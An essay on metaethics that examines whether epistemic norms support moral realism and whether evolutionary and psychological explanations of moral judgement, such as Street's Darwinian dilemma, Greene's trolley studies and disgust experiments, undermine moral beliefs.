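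McDowell finds a better argument in Sellars and Davidson. When we explain a belief by giving the believer's reasons, we show that it made sense for her to hold it, or at least seemed to, whereas when we explain an event in mechanics, we show that such things regularly happen. Concepts designed for one kind of explanation are unlikely to be definable in terms designed for the other. This doesn't contradict Davidson's view that reasons are causes, because the same thing can figure in both kinds of explanation under different descriptions. McDowell adds that, for Sellars, epistemic facts are still facts, so placing a belief in "the space of reasons" does not remove it from the world.

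Terence Cuneo, in *The Normative Web* (2007), turns the similarity between moral and epistemic norms into an argument for moral realism:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, such as the fact that a belief is unreasonable.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Cuneo supports the first premise by arguing that the usual objections to moral facts apply equally to epistemic ones. Mackie thought it odd that a fact could require something of people regardless of what they want, but "You ought not to believe that, given the evidence" seems to express such a requirement. People also disagree about what counts as good evidence, as they do about morality, and physicists don't need to mention unreasonableness to explain experiments. For the second premise, Cuneo argues that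 anyone who denies it either gives reasons, and so relies on what they deny, or gives no one a reason to agree.

The dilemma does not show that the denial is false, since there could be no reasons for belief even if nobody could have a reason to believe that there are none. Still, most people would need a very good argument to stop thinking that some beliefs are unreasonable, and on this view no argument could be good. The more promising way to resist Cuneo is to accept that there are epistemic facts but deny that they are binding in the strange way moral facts are supposed to be.

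In a broader version of the argument, which has been popular in online discussion, even plain factual beliefs depend on an "ought". If a woman asks herself why she believes there is a plate on her desk, she will say that she can see it. She is then trusting her eyes to work as they are supposed to. If she has just checked a mathematical proof, she must have tried to read the symbols as one ought to read them. Its proponents conclude that a reflective person cannot justify any "is" without accepting some "ought".

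This may be right about people who ask why they should trust their beliefs, but a cat finds its way round a plate without any view about what its eyes are for. The "ought" here is also only about working properly, as when we say that a kettle ought to switch itself off when the water boils. Someone can accept that eyes and kettles ought to work properly, and can check his figures carefully, as a con man does, without accepting that anyone ought to be kind.

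### Why anyone should care about being justified

Naturalists who want to keep epistemic norms have to explain what makes those norms binding. Simion points out that reliabilism alone does not do this, because it identifies which beliefs are justified without explaining why people *should* form beliefs by reliable processes.

According to Simion, Kornblith answers that everyone has a reason to want true beliefs because everyone wants something. Someone who wants food and shelter will do better with true beliefs about where to find them. Norms for belief therefore depend on desire, as "Buy a ticket if you want to go to Rome" does, but they apply to anyone who desires anything, including the tormentor, who has to know where the stranger is.

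Simion shares Kornblith's naturalism but raises several problems for this answer. Whether true beliefs are always the best means to what people want is an empirical question, and some psychologists have argued that people do better if they slightly overrate their looks and intelligence. Desires can also be bad. If a heavy drinker's only reason to have true beliefs about when bars open is that they help him drink, that reason seems no better than his reason to drink. And if truth matters only as a means, it seems to add nothing once a person has what he wanted, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

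The British philosopher David Papineau thinks that these norms need no special source, because there are no special norms of belief. In *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013), he accepts that doctors ought to have true beliefs about diseases, but says that this is an ordinary moral duty, like the duty to drive carefully. In his view, someone whose false beliefs about the kings of ancient Assyria will never affect anyone has done nothing wrong. He compares calling a belief "unjustified" to calling a chess move "weak". A player who doesn't care about winning, and whose opponent would be badly upset to lose, need not avoid a weak move.

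Callahan (2023), in *Why are Epistemic Reasons Normative?*, makes this hard to accept with the case of Lee, who formed no opinion about climate change when he had little evidence. He now has plenty but stays agnostic out of inertia. He can't vote, never talks about the subject, and leaves the shopping to a partner who buys green products anyway. Papineau would have to say that Lee's attitude is unjustified and that there is nothing wrong with it. Callahan thinks Lee really ought to believe what his evidence supports, and that usefulness is a poor explanation of why. A patient may be more likely to recover if he believes, against the evidence, that he will. If people should follow their evidence only because it is useful, the patient has no reason to follow his.

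Harvey Siegel argues that some rules of evidence must bind people whatever their ends. *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* sets out his argument with the example of a smoker called Mark. The rule "To improve your health, stop smoking" binds Mark only if he justifiably believes that stopping will improve his health. If the rules for justified belief are of the same kind, they bind him only if he justifiably believes that following them will lead him to the truth. Justifying that belief would take further rules, and so on indefinitely.

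The paper replies that a norm can apply to someone without binding him. In blackjack, a player who wants to win should double his stake when he holds eleven and the dealer shows six. If Jeff does this while trying to lose money, he has still made a good bet, even though he had no obligation to make it. Similarly, Mark's belief can meet the standard for justification whether or not he has a duty to meet it, so the regress never starts.

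If this reply is correct, it undermines the first premise of Cuneo's argument. A belief could be unreasonable by a standard that people have good reason to care about, without their being required to meet it regardless of what they want. Moral facts are supposed to require the tormentor to stop even if stopping serves none of his ends. Someone could therefore doubt that moral facts exist and consistently say that her doubts are reasonable.

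The instrumental view also limits what an attack on someone's justification can achieve. Suppose a critic shows that the woman has no justification for believing that cruelty is wrong. On Papineau's view, this gives her a reason to reconsider only if something of value depends on her getting the answer right. Something usually does, because she may have to decide whether to step in and help a stranger. But then a moral value makes it important for her to have true beliefs about cruelty, and it is quite possibly the value the critic has just questioned.

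## Whether an evolutionary origin undermines a value

A critic can explain where the woman's belief that cruelty is wrong came from without committing the genetic fallacy. He may conclude only that she no longer has good grounds for the belief once she knows its origin.

Richard Joyce illustrates this in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Suppose you have always believed that he lost, and then learn that someone once slipped you the pill. This doesn't show that your belief is false, and Napoleon did in fact lose. But the pill would have given you the same belief whoever had won, so your having the belief is no evidence about who won. Learning about the pill gives you a defeater for your belief, so you ought to check who won.

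Joyce thinks natural selection gave people the capacity to make moral judgements, but that other causes may determine which judgements they make. In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair describes how Joyce adapted his pill example to fit this view. In the adapted version, the pill makes people form beliefs about Napoleon, but random triggers in their surroundings determine the details. Joyce thinks that someone who learned he had taken this pill should distrust those beliefs too.

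Guy Kahane set out the pattern of such arguments in "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011):

1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why the person holds the belief.
2. Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

The causal premise alone would not support the conclusion, since every belief is explained by some process. The epistemic premise distinguishes a belief caused by taking a pill from one caused by looking at a cat on a mat. The argument also needs a bridge premise, that people are not justified in beliefs they formed through a process that does not track the truth. Reliabilists accept something like this premise even for people who know nothing about the process. Huemer would say that the woman loses her justification only when she learns about the process.

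"Track the truth" is harder to define. On the weakest reading, a process fails to track the truth if we can explain a belief it produces without mentioning or assuming that the belief is true. Sinclair shows that this is too weak to support the conclusion. Everyone is justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise does not help explain why they believe it today. Or suppose Jo believes the water in her pipes has frozen, and a chemist explains her belief by mentioning H2O but never using the word "water". That explanation does not cast doubt on her belief.

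### Harman's cat and Sturgeon's reply

Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that we never need moral facts to explain moral judgements. In his example, you turn a corner, see some children pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it, and judge at once that what they are doing is wrong. Harman compares this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of the physicist's observation includes a proton, but we can explain your judgement by mentioning only what the children did and how your upbringing has disposed you to react. Whether the act really is wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation.

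Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people often use moral facts in explanations. Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain what he did, and what he did explains why people believe he was depraved. If he had not been depraved, he would not have done those things, and people would not believe he was depraved. Likewise, if the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as giving the cat a bath, and you would not have condemned them.

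Harman instead imagines a case in which the children still burn the cat but burning it is not wrong. You would presumably still condemn them. Sturgeon replies that Harman is imagining that our moral principles are false, and that physics would do no better on such a test. If protons did not leave vapour trails, a physicist who wrongly believed that they did would still say "There goes a proton" when he saw a vapour trail.

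This shows that people who already have sound moral principles can count moral facts among the causes of their judgements, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether their principles are sound. A Space Cannibal can say that he cheered because the killing was splendid, and that without its splendour it would have been a different, duller event. The physicist's theory also predicts how the trail will curve in a magnetic field, and people who doubt the theory can check that prediction. Sturgeon's principles do not seem to make predictions that a Cannibal would have to accept as a test.

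### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Harman's argument concerns any cause of moral judgements. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) concentrates on natural selection and uses it to argue against realism about moral and other values. Realism here is the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires and feelings as well as judgements.

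She begins with judgements most people share. They think they have reason to do what helps them survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. People could instead have believed that kindness deserves punishment or that danger is a reason to do something, but creatures with those attitudes would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull to protect their young and help those who have helped them.

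Street thinks people inherit simple tendencies to feel that something calls for a certain response, not judgements such as "One ought to help those who help you". Natural selection worked on these tendencies, which then influenced what people judged once they could reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that circumstances demanded killing another man's children, and their moral judgements would probably be very different.

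Realists then have to say how this influence is related to the moral truths they believe in. Suppose they say there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might get there, but only by extraordinary luck, because the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. There are a vast number of possible values, so if natural selection pushed people towards some of them independently of the truth, most of their moral beliefs are probably false.

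A realist may answer that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street replies that reflecting on values means judging some of them by others. If natural selection distorted all the values people started with, the values they judge by are distorted too. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking* also defends the debunking argument. Even if people's values are distorted, logic is not, so they can still remove contradictions and mistakes about the facts. But this would help only if all consistent and well-informed people ended up with the same values, and the Cannibals seem to be a counterexample.

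Realists may instead say that our values are related to moral truths because natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths. Derek Parfit suggested that humans might have been selected for responding to reasons, just as giraffes were selected for their long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. In the rival explanation, which she calls the adaptive link account, values were useful because they linked circumstances to helpful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. Parents who felt that they had to feed their children would have had more surviving children whether or not the feeling was correct.

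Street argues that the adaptive link account is simpler, clearer and more informative than the tracking account. I think she is right. The tracking account has to explain how it helped a parent to recognise the truth that she ought to feed her children, and its explanation has to be that recognising this led her to feed them. But then the feeding explains the whole benefit, and the truth of what she recognised adds nothing to the explanation.

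People may not have evolved specifically to recognise moral truths. That ability, like the ability to do astrophysics, could be a by-product of general intelligence. Street replies that grasping independent moral truths would take a specialised ability, which is no more likely to arise by accident than an eye. Her reply is less convincing if ordinary reasoning is enough to find moral truths, but people would then need correct moral premises to reason from.

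A realist like Sturgeon, who identifies wrongness with some natural property, has a similar problem. He needs value judgements such as "Hitler was depraved" to discover which property it is. If natural selection distorted those judgements, he may have picked the wrong property.

The biology is also open to dispute. Street calls her own account speculative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* treats it as an open question whether the human capacity to follow norms is an adaptation. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* gives empirical and theoretical reasons to doubt the hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. The belief that it is wrong to hurt a stranger for fun is hard for these hypotheses to explain, because natural selection more obviously explains concern for relatives and allies. However, Street says that her dilemma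 does not depend on evolution in particular. If the best explanation of the woman's concern for strangers were cultural and made no reference to moral truth, realists would have to answer the same question about culture.

### How much a seeming is worth

A reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue between Obert and Subhan put a similar argument in terms of probability. Obert believes that murder is wrong because it seems wrong. The reader commented that evolutionary psychology and related theories already explain why it seems wrong, and so "screen off" people's moral perceptions from any independent moral truth. This means that once we know these explanations, the perceptions give us no further evidence about such a truth.

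Suppose the woman starts out undecided, giving the claim that cruelty is wrong a probability of 0.5. She thinks it would seem wrong to her with probability 0.9 if it were wrong, and with probability 0.3 if it were not. It does seem wrong to her. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it is wrong is now:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Now suppose she learns that evolution fully explains the seeming and is independent of the moral truth. Cruelty would then be just as likely to seem wrong to her whether or not it was wrong. If that probability is 0.8 in both cases, she gets:

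(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5

The seeming has made no difference, and any other number in place of 0.8 would give the same result, as long as it was the same in both cases. She has not learned that cruelty is acceptable, just as the person who took Joyce's pill has not learned that Napoleon won.

If she is only half convinced by the evolutionary explanation before she considers how cruelty seems to her, she can average the two sets of figures. Cruelty would then seem wrong to her with probability 0.85 if it were wrong and 0.55 if it were not, so the probability that it is wrong, given that it seems wrong, is about 0.61. Doubts about the biology therefore weaken the argument but don't eliminate its effect.

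The calculation requires both that evolution fully explains the seeming and that evolution is independent of the moral truth. Air pressure fully explains the position of a barometer's needle. Someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about tomorrow's storm from the needle, but the needle is still a good guide for someone who doesn't, because the pressure is itself evidence of a storm. Another reader of the dialogue raised this objection in general terms, saying that whatever explains moral perceptions might itself depend on the moral truth. That reader thought it obviously doesn't, but a realist would disagree.

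### Truths that could not have been otherwise

Most realists think that basic moral truths are necessary. If tormenting people for fun is wrong, it is wrong in every possible situation. This makes the critic's complaint hard to state. The critic wants to say that if cruelty had been acceptable, evolution would still have made people condemn it. But on the usual theory of such conditionals, a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause could not possibly be true. "If cruelty had been acceptable, people would have approved of it" is then just as true as the critic's claim.

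Particular moral judgements don't support him either. Sinclair uses the example of judging that Jones acts wrongly in torturing someone, where the unwanted agony makes the act wrong. If Jones's act had not been wrong, it would not have caused the agony, and Sinclair would not have condemned it. So the judgement varies with whether the act is wrong, even if we can explain the judgement without mentioning wrongness.

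The calculation has a related problem. It uses the probability that cruelty would seem wrong if it were not wrong, and it starts with a 0.5 probability that cruelty is wrong. If a necessary truth has a probability of 1, then cruelty is either certainly wrong or certainly not wrong, and a starting probability of 0.5 makes no sense.

The critic can avoid this by treating the numbers as degrees of confidence. A schoolboy may be 50 per cent confident that 221 is prime, although it is 13 times 17 and could not possibly be prime. If a calculator labels 221 as prime, he will become more confident. If he then finds that it labels every odd number as prime, he should go back to 50 per cent. The woman could reason similarly about her moral seemings, but it is less clear why she should start at 50 per cent. The boy knows something about how common prime numbers are, whereas she has to imagine how confident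 she would be about cruelty if she ignored everything that has ever seemed right or wrong to her.

A third reader of the dialogue suggested trying the same argument on mathematics. Evolution and schooling explain why people think that 5 is prime, and nobody concludes that they should doubt it. One possible answer is that the truth of arithmetic helps to explain why arithmetic was useful. If three lions went into a cave and two came out, an ancestor who thought the cave was empty was likely to be eaten. But the danger can be explained by the lion still in the cave, without any fact about numbers, so it is disputed whether mathematics is less vulnerable to the argument than values are.

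Justin Clarke-Doane argues that the critic should ask whether a person's moral beliefs could easily have been false. They could have been if the moral truth might easily have been different, which is impossible if it is necessary, or if the person might easily have believed something else. If natural selection made it almost inevitable that people would care about their children, they could not easily have believed that they had no reason to. So if their belief that they have a reason is true, it could not easily have been false, and a stronger evolutionary explanation makes the belief safer.

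Darwin speculated that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. This possibility is remote, since human ancestors were apes. Roman crowds are a more worrying comparison for the woman, because they were biologically almost identical to her and cheered when strangers died. Her belief about strangers therefore looks less secure in this respect than her belief about children.

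Clarke-Doane also argues that learning where a belief came from can undermine it only by giving the person reason to think that it could easily have been false, or that she would have held it even if it were false. A country might always have put a pill in the water that makes people believe a certain mathematical theorem, which the founders chose because it was the only one short enough to fit on the label. The theorem is true, and nobody could easily have believed anything else. But anyone who found out about the pill would want to see a proof. Clarke-Doane could reply that this person doesn't yet know that the theorem is true, and so has reason to suspect that the belief is false and could easily have been false. But then the person is not relying on the belief itself when judging whether it could easily have been false. It would be unfair to let the woman rely on her belief about cruelty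 when she judges whether that belief could easily have been false.

### Whether realists may assume that survival is good

Several realists accept that natural selection did not track moral truths but deny that it would be a coincidence if people's beliefs matched them. They look for a third factor that explains both the beliefs and the truths. David Enoch proposes survival. Natural selection favours traits that help creatures survive and reproduce, so it has given people values that tend to promote survival and reproduction. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, values that promote it will often be correct, even though nobody perceived a moral truth or formed a belief because of one.

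Erik Wielenberg instead considers the belief that one has rights, which only someone with fairly advanced mental abilities can hold. He assumes that having such abilities also gives a person rights. Evolution gave people these abilities, which make the belief both possible and true. On this account, nobody could believe that she had rights and be mistaken.

Both accounts would explain the match if their moral assumptions were true, but those assumptions are among the beliefs the critic is questioning. Vavova reports in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that Street calls this kind of reply "trivially question-begging". The person who took Joyce's pill could equally say that Napoleon lost, that the pill made him believe it, and that the pill therefore gives people true beliefs. A Cannibal could say that killing for fun is good and that his ancestors' hunting made his species think so, and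 conclude that evolution had luckily led the Cannibals to the truth. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why we should not just count it as luck that our useful beliefs are also true. Vavova compares this to a dogmatist ignoring all evidence against his view because he knows it must be misleading.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid the charge of begging the question by not choosing between a moral claim and its denial. He argues that realists can accept one horn of Street's dilemma if the claim is true and the other if it is false. For the claim that pain is bad, such an argument might go as follows. If pain is bad, natural selection pushed people roughly in the right direction by making them dislike injuries. If pain is not bad, most people's values are mistaken, and a sceptical conclusion is no objection to realism because it is correct. The argument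 doesn't beg the question, but a person who doesn't know whether pain is bad can't use it to decide whether to trust her belief that it is.

Sinclair defends making moral assumptions by comparing morality with beliefs about ordinary physical objects. To explain how people know about boulders, we have to assume that people have bodies and sense organs, and that the world is roughly as it looks. We then use these assumptions to learn more about eyesight, and may find that some of them were wrong. Sinclair thinks someone could likewise assume that goodness has to do with people's well-being, and then look for judgements that respond to well-being. On his proposal, unlike Enoch's, moral facts would help explain particular moral judgements.

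A Cannibal could use the same method, starting from the assumption that goodness has to do with a good kill. Each side could then explain why its own judgements are reliable, but neither would be likely to convince the other. The same would be true of two people who trusted completely different senses, though such people do not seem to exist.

### What the critic is allowed to assume

If the woman may not assume any moral truth, we can ask what the critic may assume. Vavova argues that the critic has a problem of his own, because "evolution gives you no good reason to trust your moral beliefs" can mean two things.

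The critic may mean that she has no good reason to think her moral beliefs are true. She will reply that she has plenty, such as the stranger's pain. He must then insist that a good reason be independent of everything in question. But nobody has such a reason to trust their senses either, as Huemer also argued, and anyone who sets aside everything they learned from their senses must also set aside the theory of evolution. On this version of the argument, nobody is justified in believing anything about the world, and evolution is irrelevant to that conclusion. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* states the debunking argument in roughly this form, as the claim that we have no good reason to think our evolved moral faculties are reliably connected to moral truths.

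He may instead mean that she has good reason to think her moral beliefs are *false*, or at least unreliable. This argument is more promising because it uses evidence from biology and does not automatically apply to eyesight. But he then has to show that the values evolution encouraged differ from the correct ones, and he can't do that without some idea of which values are correct. Vavova's example is racism. Evolution may have encouraged people to be suspicious of those who look different from them, and most of us conclude that this suspicion is mistaken because we already believe that racial discrimination is wrong. If we may assume nothing about morality, then for all we know it consists of surviving and raising children, and the values evolution encouraged are correct.

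In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova presents the Darwinian critic with another dilemma, about what counts as evidence of error and how a person could rationally respond to it. If all of a person's moral beliefs are under suspicion, that person has none left to correct them with.

The critic can answer that he does not need to know which values are correct. Street says in later work that there are infinitely many coherent sets of values, so it would be a striking coincidence if ours were the right one. Vavova replies that there are also infinitely many coherent sets of beliefs about everything else, and at most one of them is entirely true, so Street's argument again leads to scepticism about all beliefs.

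I don't think eyesight and moral judgement are quite alike. Our best theory of eyesight explains why it is mostly reliable, since an animal that could not tell where the boulders were would keep bumping into them. The explanation is circular, because we used our eyes to arrive at it, but biologists might have found instead that eyes evolved only to attract mates. Our best theory of moral judgement explains its reliability only if we add a moral premise such as Enoch's. This is a reason to be less confident in our moral judgements than in our eyesight, but not obviously a reason to give up moral beliefs altogether.

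The argument may also apply to beliefs about what it is reasonable to believe. People think that if every tiger they have met ate meat, they have reason to expect the next one to. Natural selection would have encouraged them to think so whether or not there were independent truths about reasons for belief. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the common response that the argument must then refute realism about reasons for belief too, and that it would be crazy to say that what people have reason to believe depends on their attitudes. Street accepts that her argument extends this far. Vavova objects that the critic is offering a reason for belief, and cannot expect people to accept it after telling them not to trust their judgements about such reasons.

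Pickering (2020), in *Why Answer the Epistemic Challenge?*, doubts that anyone needs to explain why moral beliefs are reliable. Following G. E. Moore's reply to sceptics about the physical world, she argues that it is always more reasonable to keep ordinary evaluative beliefs than to give them up because of such an argument. The woman is more confident that cruelty is wrong than that Street's premises are true. But the person who took the pill may also be more confident that Napoleon lost than that he himself was drugged, and part of what he learns is that he should not rely on his confidence.

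### Why constructivists escape

Street thinks people should respond to the dilemma by giving up realism, not their values, and her own constructivism is one alternative. Constructivists agree with realists that it is no coincidence if people mostly value the right things. But realists have to say that natural selection led people towards values that were already correct, while constructivists can say that natural selection and other causes gave people their starting values, and that what is correct for them depends on those values.

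For example, Street thinks it is bad to break one's bones and that everyone knows it. Natural selection led people to regard broken bones as bad, and the judgement survives when they examine it in the light of their other values. On her view, that is enough to make it true. People can still be mistaken, as a man may be when he thinks he has reason to treat members of another group worse than his own, because his judgement would not survive the same examination.

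Sinclair makes a more general point about views on which moral facts depend on people's minds. Suppose an act is wrong if it tends to horrify a certain kind of person in certain circumstances. To find out whether it is wrong, we can put people like that in those circumstances and see whether the act horrifies them. It doesn't matter that their horror has an evolutionary explanation, because we are investigating what horrifies them.

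Joyce rejects such views, arguing that people use moral language as though moral requirements apply to everyone, whatever they want. Sinclair replies that people also use moral language as though some of their moral judgements are justified. If the way they talk is good evidence that morality is independent of our minds, it is equally good evidence against Joyce's conclusion that no moral judgement is justified. People must give up at least one of these assumptions, and the debunking argument does not determine which.

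Constructivists avoid this problem, but their view has the kind of implication already seen in Street's treatment of Caligula. If evolution gave the Cannibals a coherent love of killing, her theory implies that they have reason to kill. A realist who finds this harder to believe than an unexplained coincidence can reasonably stay a realist. Street's argument also relies on the premise that people's values are *not* mostly mistaken, since otherwise scepticism would not count against realism. She can surely use that premise against realists, who accept it. But her argument gives someone who wonders whether their values are mistaken no reason to think that they aren't.

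### Evolution and the badness of pain

Felt pain seemed to be the best candidate for something people can know is bad just by feeling it. If Rawlette is right that people learn what badness is from agony, realists can reply to Harman and Street that the badness of pain helps cause the belief that it is bad. Evolution explains why a burn hurts, but the badness of the pain can still help cause the belief, just as a cat on the mat helps cause the belief that it is there even though evolution explains why people have eyes.

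Street answers with a second dilemma, which depends on what pain is. Realists may say that a sensation can be a pain even if the creature feeling it has no inclination to stop it. Against this, Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He has good reasons to let his leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself is one of them. The Darwinian dilemma also applies here, because a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have few descendants. We can therefore explain why people think such sensations are bad without assuming that they are.

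Alternatively, realists may say that a sensation is a pain only if the creature having it takes it, without reflection, as a reason to make it stop. This fits the patients with asymbolia, who do not have pains on Street's definition. But the badness of pain then depends on an evaluative attitude, though one that a grizzly bear could have. Street concludes that pain is not bad independently of our attitudes.

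Realists can accept much of this. They may say that they always accepted that suffering involves minding something, and claim only that suffering is bad whatever anyone *judges* about it. They could apply this to Parfit's man, who does not care about his future agony but will mind it when it comes. Street's second dilemma does not refute this weaker realism. The realist still has to explain how people know that minding a sensation gives them a reason to stop it. Rawlette could say that people know it from what suffering is like, while Street would say that people could hardly have evolved to think anything else.

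Street limits her discussion to whether someone's pain gives *that person* a reason to stop it, because she thinks this is the hardest case for her view. The woman's belief is about somebody else's pain, and natural selection favored caring about one's own pain more than caring about a stranger's.

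## What experiments on moral judgement can undermine

A critic who doubts only some moral beliefs avoids Vavova's objection, because people can still use their other moral beliefs to correct the doubtful ones. He can accept that suffering is bad, for example, and use experiments to argue that people should distrust certain other moral judgements. He can also test his premise about what causes those judgements on living people, whereas Street and Joyce had to speculate about human ancestors.

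### Trolleys in a brain scanner

Much of this research uses the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person, and most people say you may do so. In the footbridge case, you are standing above the track beside a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Most people say you may not, although here too one person would die instead of five. Philosophers have long looked for a principle that justifies both judgements, and have found counterexamples to nearly every proposal.

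The psychologist Joshua Greene and four colleagues looked instead for the cause of the difference. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene 2001) reports two experiments, each with nine undergraduates, who considered 60 dilemmas while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the proposed act would seriously injure particular people and did not just redirect an existing threat. Pushing the man is therefore personal, and hitting the switch is not. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. The researchers called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

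In the second experiment, the researchers also measured how long people took to answer. If someone who approves of pushing the man has to overcome an emotional response, she should take longer than someone who disapproves. In personal dilemmas, approving answers did take longer, averaging 6.8 seconds, compared with 5.0 for disapproving ones.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, explains what was wrong with this comparison. Some of the personal "dilemmas" were easy, such as whether an architect may push his hateful boss off a building. Suppose nine people all say no to that case after four seconds. In the footbridge case, three of them say yes and six say no, all after seven seconds. Across both cases, the "yes" answers average 7.0 seconds and the "no" answers 5.2, even though both answers took the same time in the footbridge case, the only one where people disagreed.

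McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and colleagues (2009), in *A Reanalysis of the Personal/Impersonal Distinction in Moral Psychology Research*, reanalysed the original data and found that they did not support the prediction. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, replied that these critics had ignored later studies and confused his theory with one way of sorting dilemmas. But he accepts in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010) that the response times from 2001 add no support to his conclusions.

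Greene's dual-process theory says that automatic emotional responses typically produce deontological judgements, such as the verdict against pushing the man, and that slower, controlled reasoning typically produces consequentialist ones. Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, whereas deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. In a 2008 study by Greene and his colleagues, a distracting task slowed consequentialist answers to hard personal dilemmas but did not make them rarer, and it did not slow deontological answers. A 2007 study found that patients with damage to an area involved in emotion were more willing than other people to approve of acts like pushing the man. As Berker remarks, many such patients also make disastrous decisions in their own lives, so it would be odd to recommend judging as they do.

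### Disgust

Psychologists have also tried to change moral judgements by provoking an unrelated emotion. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then judged short stories, some of which contained the word. In one, a student representative named Dan tries to choose discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Participants whose version contained their word rated Dan's conduct as more wrong than the others did, and some said he seemed to be up to something. Their ratings were still near the "not wrong" end of the scale.

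If disgust at a word can make someone suspicious of Dan, she should not trust her suspicion. The moral premise is hard to reject, because a hypnotist's choice of word has no bearing on Dan's character. But the empirical premise has not held up well as a claim about moral judgement in general.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies that provoked disgust before or during a moral judgement. On average, disgusted participants condemned the acts more harshly by 0.11 standard deviations (*d* = 0.11). At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other participant about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if disgust had no effect. The effect was largest in studies that used tastes or smells to provoke disgust. But researchers are more likely to publish studies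 that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to –0.01.

Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz reported in 2011, in a study with 57 participants, that people made harsher moral judgements after a bitter drink. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, repeated the study with 1,137 participants in 11 samples and found no reliable effect.

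People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so differences in disgust sensitivity account statistically for about 5 per cent of the variation in how harshly people judge. This doesn't establish that disgust causes the harshness, since a strict upbringing might produce both. Experiments that use bitter drinks to induce disgust also provide little evidence about disgust at the act itself, which might still sustain a particular person's verdict.

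### Condemning without a reason

Haidt also argued that people often condemn an act first and look for reasons afterwards. In an unpublished 2000 study, *Moral Dumbfounding*, he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students. One story they gave the students was about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students condemned them. When the interviewer pointed out that there would be no pregnancy and no harm, some students gave up their reasons but still said they just knew it was wrong.

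Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that people tended not to believe the story's claim that the affair between the brother and sister was harmless. Someone who thinks it would probably hurt the siblings has a reason to condemn it, even if the interviewer won't accept that reason. When the researchers took account of the reasons people still held, hardly anyone seemed to condemn the affair without one.

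McHugh and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, replied that agreeing with a reason is different from judging on the basis of it, as in Turri's case of the two jurors. They checked whether participants mentioned harm without prompting and whether participants applied the same standard to other cases. Few did both consistently, and some still admitted they had no reason for their verdict.

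Even real dumbfounding would not show that a verdict is unjustified. People may also be unable to say why it is bad for a stranger to be in agony, as the regress of reasons would lead us to expect. So a critic of the verdict against incest needs a more specific objection to it.

Greene gives an argument of this kind. Two half-siblings in Britain met as adults and fell in love. Suppose that both have had operations that make children nearly impossible. Children of close relatives are more likely to have genetic diseases, and this probably explains why people evolved an aversion to incest. Greene adds the normative premise that a danger to children long ago is morally irrelevant if the act doesn't carry that danger now. He concludes that if the relationship does no harm on the whole, and nobody has a justification for condemning it that doesn't rest on intuition, we have no reason to think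 it wrong.

This is a good argument against someone whose only ground is the aversion. But it demands a lot to ask for a justification that does not rest on intuition, because the judgement that harm is bad might not have one either. Greene can reply that he has not offered a debunking explanation of that judgement, though Street would say that she has.

### The verdict against pushing the man

In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer used Greene's results to argue that people should distrust their verdict about the footbridge case. He suggested that humans evolved strong reactions to hitting, pushing and strangling because for most of their history there was no other way to hurt anyone. He thought it made no moral difference whether a killer used a method available a million years ago or one invented in the last two centuries.

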